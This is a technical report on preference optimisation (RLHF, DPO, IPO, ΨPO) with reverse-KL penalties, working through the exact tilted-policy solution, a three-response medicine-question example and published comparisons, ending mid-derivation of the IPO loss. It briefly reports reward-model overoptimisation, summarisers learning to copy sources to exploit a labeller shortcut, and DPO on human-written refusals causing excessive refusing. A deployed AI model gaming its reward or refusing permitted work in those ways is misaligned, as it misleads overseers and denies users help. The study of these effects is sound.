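# Preference optimisation with a reverse-KL penalty (DPO, IPO, ΨPO, RSO) and its use in constrained alignment

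## Preference data, reward and the reverse-KL penalty

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers apply it late in training, once the model writes fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, better written or safer. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a scoring model to the judgements and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO) and rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) replace the reinforcement learning with a simple loss on compared responses, and ΨPO is a general objective that contains DPO and IPO as special cases. All of these methods address the same problem of raising a score subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting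 model. Constrained alignment adds a second score, for safety, and aims for the most helpful model whose average safety reaches a required level.

These methods share a problem whose exact solution can be derived in a few lines. Each method's relation to that solution explains much of what it can and cannot do.

### Policies and comparisons

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability π(y|x) of the whole response (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). In reinforcement-learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions.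 Here the prompt is the situation and the complete response counts as a single action, which simplifies the algebra.

Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a pretrained model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses. The reference policy stays frozen while training updates a copy of it, π.

Each data point is a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of a prompt, the response a judge preferred and the response the judge rejected. The comparison distribution, μ, is the distribution that produced the two responses. In the standard pipeline μ is π_ref, because developers sample both responses from the supervised model. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model, so μ and π_ref differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest first fitting π_ref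 to the preferred responses when that model is unavailable. This narrows the gap between μ and π_ref but does not close it.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons because people in their early experiments with absolute scores could not make fine numerical distinctions consistently. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

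### From comparisons to a reward

To turn noisy choices into a score, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Doubling every reward does change them, turning a 73% preference into an 88% one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" because its zero point is arbitrary, but the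 term is slightly inaccurate, since the scale affects the probabilities.

The assumption is strong, and Raheja and Pochhi list two ways it fails. The first is a cycle in preferences. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pairing. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two figures imply that A beats C about 69% of the time, but the judges choose A only 40% of the time, so no reward function fits all three figures. The second failure is disagreement between groups of annotators with different tastes. Pooling their comparisons treats the groups as one average judge, and pairwise choices alone do not contain enough information to separate them again.

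RLHF, in its standard form, then proceeds in two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They typically take the supervised model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which amounts to choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. In the second, they train the policy to

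maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that π itself generates. The weight β is a positive number that the developer picks. The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards the better ones in small steps.

### Which KL, and why penalise it

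The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ).

The divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is not symmetric, so the order of p and q matters. The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which puts the trained policy first and averages the log-ratio log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from that policy. Forward KL averages over the target distribution instead, and ordinary supervised training minimises a forward KL with the dataset as the target.

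If a policy π always gives one answer that π_ref gives half the time, its reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is infinite because π never gives the other answers that π_ref produces. If π instead sometimes gives an answer that π_ref never gives, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL can be small. A reverse penalty therefore discourages adding new answers much more strongly than dropping existing ones. It is also convenient in practice because the optimiser needs samples only from the policy it is training, and can include the penalty in each sampled response's score as r(x, y) − β log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

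Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps responses varied. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable, since that model was trained only on responses from around π_ref. It also preserves coherence and relevance, because their labellers judged only style. Ziegler and colleagues write that optimising their sentiment reward without the penalty would lead to incoherent text.

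Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that even a perfect reward model would not make the penalty redundant. Maximising expected reward alone puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response, however good the reward is and however thorough the search, and people rarely want a model that gives only one response.

Real reward models are imperfect, so a policy can be overoptimised against them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, training weaker proxy reward models on its labels, and optimising policies against the proxies. The gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL from the initial policy, then declines even as the proxy score keeps climbing. In the paper's reinforcement-learning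 set-up, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, which suggests that the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

How far a policy should move from its reference depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution and shows that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the reference. The useful KL limit therefore grows with the logarithm of the dataset size, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats. The formula fits the paper's experiments with R² between 97% and 99%, although a large reward model, rather than humans, judged the outputs.

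A reverse-KL penalty cannot correct preference data that measures the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 human choices, with β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But the models had mostly learned to copy. In the news summaries, 98% of sentences came whole from the source, as did 71% in the Reddit summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would mean that the models were partly optimised for that shortcut.

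### The exact solution

For one prompt, write the objective out as a sum and take −β outside:

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )
= −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

This looks almost like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and define the tilted policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

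Substituting it in, the objective becomes

−β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x).

The first term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, while the second does not depend on π. So the tilted policy is the unique optimum, with value β log Z(x), and any other policy falls short by exactly β KL(π‖π*). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) gives the same proof for an arbitrary score in place of r, which matters when safety is also considered. Before DPO, Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check how close their trained policies came to the optimum.

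Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. In their view, this explains why the penalised objective works, and the label "reinforcement learning" adds little.

The derivation does not depend on where r came from. As Wachi and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry model is used only to estimate r from comparisons. A reward written by hand or fitted to star ratings would give the same tilted form. If human preferences are cyclic, the formula is still correct, and the error is in the reward used.

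Because tilting multiplies the reference probabilities, a response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability at any finite reward. A neural language model seldom assigns an exact zero, however, and at low β the reference policy offers only limited protection against rare responses becoming likely. Suppose π_ref produces one response once in a trillion samples and a rival nearly always. At β = 1, the rare response needs a reward lead of about 28 to become as likely as the rival. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it needs a lead of only 2.8, which under Bradley–Terry corresponds to being preferred to the rival in 94% of comparisons.

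Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, and it fits neatly with the blind spot of Bradley–Terry: the one thing that comparisons cannot reveal about r is the one thing the optimal policy does not need. Taking logarithms of the tilted policy gives the relation in reverse,

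r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

so β times the log-ratio equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPO gets its loss by putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels.

The cancellation is valuable because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it infeasible to compute even though the optimum has a short formula. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used continuations of only 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 strings.

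Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to mean 0 and variance 1. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy concentrates on the highest-reward response among those π_ref can produce, and as β grows, the policy approaches π_ref.

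If rewards under π_ref are normally distributed with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β and produces a KL of s²/(2β²) nats. Halving β therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the KL, and the gain equals s√(2 KL). Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their normal model, no policy with the same KL can achieve a higher average reward. The calculation also offers a simple explanation for the square-root curve that experimenters repeatedly find early in training. Korbak and colleagues had listed this curve among the things their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

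Training may not fully reach the tilted policy. Ziegler and colleagues found a sizeable gap between their policies and the estimated optimum after two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments. Longer training largely closed the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. To fix this, they adjusted β during training until the policy reached a chosen KL, 6 nats for one style task and 10 for the other.

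### A three-response example

From here on, this report uses an example small enough to compute by hand, with one prompt and three possible responses. The prompt is a question about combining two medicines. Response A is a full answer that includes risky details, B is a careful answer that leaves them out, and C is a refusal. The reward r measures helpfulness. A second score, g, measures safety, and higher values mean safer responses. The example uses β = 1.

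| Response | π_ref | r | g | π_ref × exp(r) | Tilted policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full but risky | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 3.695 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B, careful | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C, refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 4.710, and dividing each entry by Z gives the tilted policy. Each log-ratio equals the reward minus log Z, where log Z = 1.55, so the log-ratios in adjacent rows differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

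Staying at π_ref gives an average reward of 1.30 with no penalty, so the objective is 1.30. Always giving A has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.69 nats, for an objective of 1.31, which is only slightly better. The tilted policy has an average reward of 1.74 and a penalty of 0.19, for an objective of 1.55. Changing β moves the optimum between the reference and always giving A. At β = 10 the optimum is about (0.535, 0.290, 0.175), close to the reference, and at β = 0.1 the risky answer, A, has more than 99.99% of the probability.

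Now suppose the policy must also have an average safety of at least b = 0. The reference policy already falls short, with an average of −0.15, and optimising for reward lowers the average to about −0.66 in the tilted policy. The rewards and safety scores rank the three responses in opposite orders, so the tilted policy's average safety falls steadily as β shrinks, and even the strongest possible penalty only brings it back to −0.15. No choice of β therefore meets the threshold, so the objective has to include the safety score g.

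### Where these methods are in use

DPO and its relatives usually train offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new responses. Evidence of current use comes mainly from open models, because many leading developers do not publish their full training process. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of modern post-training. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, apply supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to Japanese models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes its DPO settings from OLMo 3, an open model released in 2025, which is indirect evidence that OLMo 3 was also trained with DPO. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Its developers ran DPO for writing, instruction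 following and safety on more than 100,000 pairs, with β = 0.1 and one pass through the data. For the safety pairs, they first considered using refusals written by people as the preferred responses. Those refusals were very improbable under the supervised model, and training towards them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. The developers switched to refusals that the supervised model generated when given a suitable instruction, and report that these side effects went away.

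## Direct preference optimisation (DPO)

The tilted policy is the best policy for a known reward, but the reward is unknown at the start of training. RLHF first fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it, while DPO combines these two stages into one. Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula for a reward's optimal policy can also be solved for the reward, so a developer can fit a policy directly to the comparisons and compute the reward from that policy.

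### Deriving the loss

The reward, as derived above, equals β times the log-ratio of its tilted policy π*, plus the prompt constant β log Z(x). Write this once for y_w and once for y_l and subtract, and the constant cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ).

Applying σ to the right-hand side gives the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers y_w, now in terms of policies alone.

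The policy π* is still unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the π that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

where the average runs over the triples in the dataset. This is the reward model's loss with r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), the implicit reward, in place of a separate scoring network. Each pair requires only four numbers: the log-probabilities of two responses under two models. PPO also needs a reward model, a value model that predicts future reward, and fresh responses throughout training. Generating those responses is usually slow, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, point out.

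Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response a positive probability, any reward function can be written this way, up to a constant for each prompt. For each reward function, the tilted policy is the only one whose implicit reward matches it up to such a constant.

### The gradient

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

∇L = −β E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ].

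The last bracket raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it, σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ), scales the update. It equals the probability that a Bradley–Terry model using the current policy's implicit rewards would give to the wrong choice. At the start π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate into producing meaningless text.

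The weighting also explains where training converges. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, and let m be A's lead in implicit reward. The pairs that A won raise m with total weight 0.73 × σ(−m), and the pairs that B won lower it with total weight 0.27 × σ(m). These weights are equal at m = 1, which is the true reward difference. But at β = 0.1, a lead of 1 in implicit reward requires a log-ratio difference of 10, so the odds of A against B must grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model for a 73% preference.

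### What the equivalence theorem requires

DPO's minimiser is the RLHF optimum if four conditions hold: the data are unlimited, the compared pairs cover every response that π_ref can produce, judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy class contains every possible distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result behind this. With unlimited data, the best predictor for a logistic loss is the log-odds of the preference, log( p/(1 − p) ), where p is the probability that a response wins. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the reward difference. A policy whose implicit rewards match these differences on every pair must have β × log-ratio = r + constant, and because probabilities sum to one, only the tilted policy satisfies this.

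In the three-response example with β = 1, the steps look like this:

| Pair | Judges preferring the first | Log-odds | Ratio under π_ref | Ratio after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 1 | 1.67 | 4.53 |
| B and C | 73% | 1 | 1.50 | 4.08 |
| A and C | 88% | 2 | 2.50 | 18.47 |

DPO multiplies each reference ratio by the exponential of the log-odds. The only distribution with those ratios is the tilted policy computed earlier, (0.784, 0.173, 0.042), so its log-ratios recover the rewards up to a constant. The first two rows determine the third, so the data only needs enough pairs to link all the responses.

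Coverage fails if the dataset compares only A and B. The loss then fixes the ratio of A to B at 4.53 but doesn't constrain the share of refusals, c, so a policy that refuses 90% of the time can have the same loss as the tilted policy. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to argue that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those DPO can reach. Its counterexample gives the third response zero probability under π_ref, but DPO assumes that all these probabilities are positive. When they are, the argument no longer distinguishes the two methods. The policy that refuses 90% of the time is also the RLHF optimum for a reward model that scores C at 5.3, and comparisons between A and B cannot rule out that score. RLHF does better here only if its reward model generalises better to responses that the dataset doesn't compare.

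With limited data, DPO fits sampling noise. Suppose ten judges compare A with B and nine choose A, which happens about 16% of the time when the true rate is 73%. The estimated log-odds are then 2.2 instead of 1. If the data also contain exact rates for B against C and nothing on A against C, the resulting policy produces A 92% of the time instead of 78%. If all ten judges choose A, the loss has no minimum, a problem that IPO was designed to solve.

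If Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds sum to zero around any triangle, from A to B to C and back to A. Wills and colleagues call the average squared deviation from zero the triangle-curl and prove that it is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward exists. For the 60% cycle described earlier, the log-odds sum to 1.22. Given equal numbers of each pair, DPO's best policy is then π_ref itself, so the model learns nothing. If the dataset leaves out the comparison between C and A, the same judges' preferences lead to a policy of about (0.63, 0.25, 0.11). When Bradley–Terry fails, what the model learns therefore depends partly on which pairs are collected. Bradley–Terry can also fail without a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the ranking is consistent but the log-odds sum to 1, and DPO's best fit predicts 66%, 66% and 80%. Wills and colleagues show that a larger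 network cannot remove this error.

A restricted policy class also makes DPO's result depend on which responses the data pair. Suppose the model cannot change the ratio of B's probability to C's, so training can only move probability between A and the other two. Within that limit, the RLHF optimum gives A a probability of 80%, whatever the comparisons were. DPO gives A 73% if the data pair it only with B, and 88% if they pair it only with C. Wills and colleagues cite Gopalan and colleagues (2026) on this kind of failure in DPO. Real networks are restricted in another way, because they share parameters across prompts. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, note that the RLHF optimum doesn't depend on the distribution of prompts. That holds when the policy can be optimised separately for each prompt, but a network with shared parameters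 has to trade some prompts off against others.

Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Wills and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall in preference accuracy, which measures how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with π_ref. The shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss), so a loss within 0.005 of the minimum guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best. Even when accuracy is high, both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves, and the policy may still favour the response that judges like less. If judges preferred C to A 60% of the time, for example, the optimum would still produce A more often, because π_ref favours A by 2.5 to 1.

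### Same optimum, different route

Rafailov and colleagues prove only that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, not that it follows the same path during training or stays at the same KL distance from π_ref along the way. Descriptions of DPO often overstate this result. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated through the use of the reference model", which a reader could take to mean any of these three claims.

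RLHF and DPO update the policy differently from the first step. Suppose each of the three responses has its own adjustable logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability, and training starts from π_ref. The gradient of the RLHF objective changes the logits of A, B and C in the proportions +0.35, −0.09 and −0.26. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO changes them in the proportions +0.20, 0 and −0.20. RLHF weights each response by how often the policy produces it, while DPO weights it by how often it appears in the dataset. Both methods still end at the same policy if all four conditions hold, but they may end at different policies if one fails or training stops early.

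RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates, whereas DPO's loss depends on π only through the responses in the dataset. When the data compare only A and B, a policy that refuses 20% of the time has a KL of 0.07 nats from the reference and one that refuses 90% of the time has a KL of 1.15 nats, yet their DPO losses are identical. So β determines the KL of DPO's population optimum, but it doesn't cap the KL of the trained model. A DPO run and a PPO run with the same β may therefore stop at quite different distances from the reference, so a fair comparison has to measure the KL.

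### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO at NeurIPS 2023, with tests on three tasks. In the most controlled task, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could plot reward against KL for many runs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Because both methods have the same optimum, this result is evidence of how well each one optimised in this set-up.

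The DPO paper's experiment on summarising Reddit posts used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, each at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. PPO's win rate fell more than DPO's at higher temperatures. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

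The third task was single-turn dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, trained on about 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected. DPO did about as well as drawing 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, with far less computation. The researchers could not get good results from a publicly available PPO model for this data, so the task provides little evidence about how DPO compares with reinforcement learning. All these models are very small by current standards, and the results depend on how well the researchers tuned PPO.

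### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

Unlike standard DPO, online methods generate new responses from the current policy during training. In 2024 Xu and colleagues argued that PPO had looked weak in academic tests because of poor tuning. They improved PPO by using larger batches, normalising the estimates of how much better each response was than expected, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates responses, labels them and runs DPO on the new pairs.

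| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score, same models | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems, same models | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

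APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems, and their rows show the share of problems solved. The gap between PPO and DPO was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

The programming results are striking, but they don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. On CodeContests, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, while PPO generated its own programs and received a reward when they passed the tests. Tuning also mattered a great deal. Before Xu and colleagues improved it, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the starting model's rate. Updating the reference policy during training also changes PPO's target, which is then no longer the tilted version of the original π_ref. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved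 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly below the starting model's 30.0%, although Xu and colleagues write that PPO beats other methods "in all cases".

Their safety experiments show that DPO is sensitive to how well the reference policy matches the data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, with a helpfulness score of +2.46. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised it to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86. From the same safety-tuned model, PPO reached 99.6% safety and +4.47 helpfulness.

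Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both DPO and PPO on the same five datasets. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher for every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean difference of 0.7. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average safety advantage of 2.3 points came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, while switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset raised the score from 61.0 to 62.2.

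*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fresh samples account for the online advantage by using the IPO loss for both kinds of training and changing only the source of the responses. A separate "golden" preference model judged the results. At the same KL from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons on all four datasets. Its best results were also higher, though only slightly on two of them. The result is more convincing because only offline training had the benefit of a search over settings.

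The gap between online and offline training is also puzzling, because the preference model that guided online training had learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations. Neither wider coverage nor better responses in the offline dataset closed the gap convincingly, and larger policies did not close it either. Offline policies were better at telling which of two responses a judge would prefer, but worse at writing good ones. Offline training improved when the dataset contained responses close to those of the starting model, which resembles the first stage of online training. Tang and colleagues expect similar results for DPO, but did not test DPO in their main experiments.

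*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO on one narrow task, turning spoken-style requests into audio settings. GRPO is an online algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against their group average. It kept every output in the required format even with no KL penalty, while DPO lost the format at low β. However, GRPO's reward subtracted a point for every format error, an explicit signal that DPO lacked. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model family, tests offline DPO, a version that adjusts for response length, and online DPO, which applies the same loss to freshly generated responses, along with several combinations of offline and online DPO.

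## The ΨPO objective and identity preference optimisation (IPO)

DPO's loss has no minimum when all judges prefer the same response in a pair, because the Bradley–Terry model can match a unanimous preference only with an infinite reward difference. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace this weakness to the way RLHF and DPO convert preferences into rewards. They propose a more general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO), that allows other conversions. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is the simplest case, which uses the preference probabilities unchanged.

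### The general objective

Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ for a given prompt, and let Ψ be any non-decreasing function of that probability. ΨPO looks for the policy that will

maximise E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π and y′ comes from the comparison distribution μ. Averaging over y′ gives each response a score of its own,

u(y) = E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ], with y′ drawn from μ.

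Because μ is fixed, u doesn't depend on π, and the objective is again an average score minus a reverse-KL penalty. The derivation of the tilted policy works for any score, so the optimum is always proportional to π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β), and Ψ and μ affect it only through u.

When Ψ is the logit, log( q/(1 − q) ), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, ΨPO has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO for any μ. Under Bradley–Terry, the logit of p(y ≻ y′) is r(y) − r(y′), so u(y) equals r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every response, so it drops out when the policy is normalised.

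When Bradley–Terry fails, RLHF, DPO and ΨPO with the logit may not all agree. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO still matches RLHF, provided that a best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward exists and RLHF uses it. ΨPO with the logit can differ from both because it averages log-odds, and the Bradley–Terry fit does not. In the earlier case, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, averaging the log-odds with uniform μ puts neighbouring responses 0.667 apart, while DPO's best fit puts them 0.685 apart. The difference is small here, but it means that DPO is a special case of ΨPO only under Bradley–Terry.

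If Ψ is the identity, the objective is IPO, and u(y) is the share of comparisons that y would win against responses from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO, in the case μ = π_ref, as the ordinary RLHF objective with a different reward, the average preference for y over responses from π_ref. A developer could estimate that reward and run reinforcement learning on it, but Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps.

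Raheja and Pochhi's survey credits its definition of ΨPO to Azar and colleagues but uses the name for a different family of losses. In the original, Ψ is applied to a preference probability and determines which policy is best. The survey instead defines Ψ as a convex function of β times the policy's margin, which is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so Ψ determines how heavily training penalises each error. Under this definition, DPO has Ψ(z) = −log σ(z) and IPO has Ψ(z) = (z − 1)².

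### Why certain preferences defeat the penalty

The logit causes a problem when judges always prefer y to y′. Under Bradley–Terry, σ(r(y) − r(y′)) equals 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of y against y′ by exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β). This factor is then infinite at any penalty strength β > 0, so y′ gets probability zero.

Few real preferences are that certain, but small samples make them look certain, so the problem arises even where human opinion is divided. If 80% of judges prefer y, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time. A single judge always gives a recorded preference of 0% or 100%, and preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair. Jiang, Huang and Wei write in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2024) that deterministic preferences are the usual case in practice.

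The conclusion is exact only if training can adjust each response's probability independently and continues until the loss stops falling. A language model shares parameters across prompts, and developers usually stop after one or a few passes over the data, which Azar and colleagues acknowledge as an extra form of regularisation. For real models, the argument supports the weaker claim that β constrains DPO less the longer it trains on one-off judgements.

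In theory, RLHF has the same problem of infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues suggest that it is less affected in practice because the reward model underfits. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite, so the KL penalty weighted by β can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. The explanation is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment on it, and at low β even a modest difference in reward can still move the policy far from the reference.

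Azar and colleagues also object to how the logit weights improvements in win rate. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds as much to the logit as raising it from 50% to 67%, whereas under the identity the first improvement adds 0.01 and the second 0.17. Which weighting is better depends on what the developer wants. If Bradley–Terry is true and the reward matters in its own right, the identity discards information, because reward leads of 5 and 10 both mean winning more than 99% of the time. IPO would then miss the RLHF optimum even with unlimited data.

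### Deriving the IPO loss

Write a(y) for the log-ratio of a response and h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′) for the margin. At the IPO optimum, every pair satisfies

h(y, y′) = ( u(y) − u(y′) )/β.

Azar and colleagues turn these equations into one loss by squaring the error and averaging over pairs from μ:

E[ ( h(y, y′) − (u(y) − u(y′))/β )² ].

The loss is zero at the optimum. The uniqueness theorem establishes that it has no other local or global minimum if μ and π_ref have the same support and the search is limited to policies with that support. The proof uses the fact that the loss is quadratic in the logits. It is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged.

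Without the support condition, the theorem fails because nothing fixes the probability of a response that μ never produces. DPO leaves the refusal rate unconstrained for the same reason when the data compare only A and B. This is Jiang and colleagues' main objection to IPO, and they say that real data almost always contain too few constraints. Their alternative adds an explicit term that rewards high likelihood on the supervised data.

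The loss above also contains u, which nobody observes. The data record only a label I for each pair, equal to 1 if y won and 0 if y′ won. Azar and colleagues substitute that label for the unknown difference:

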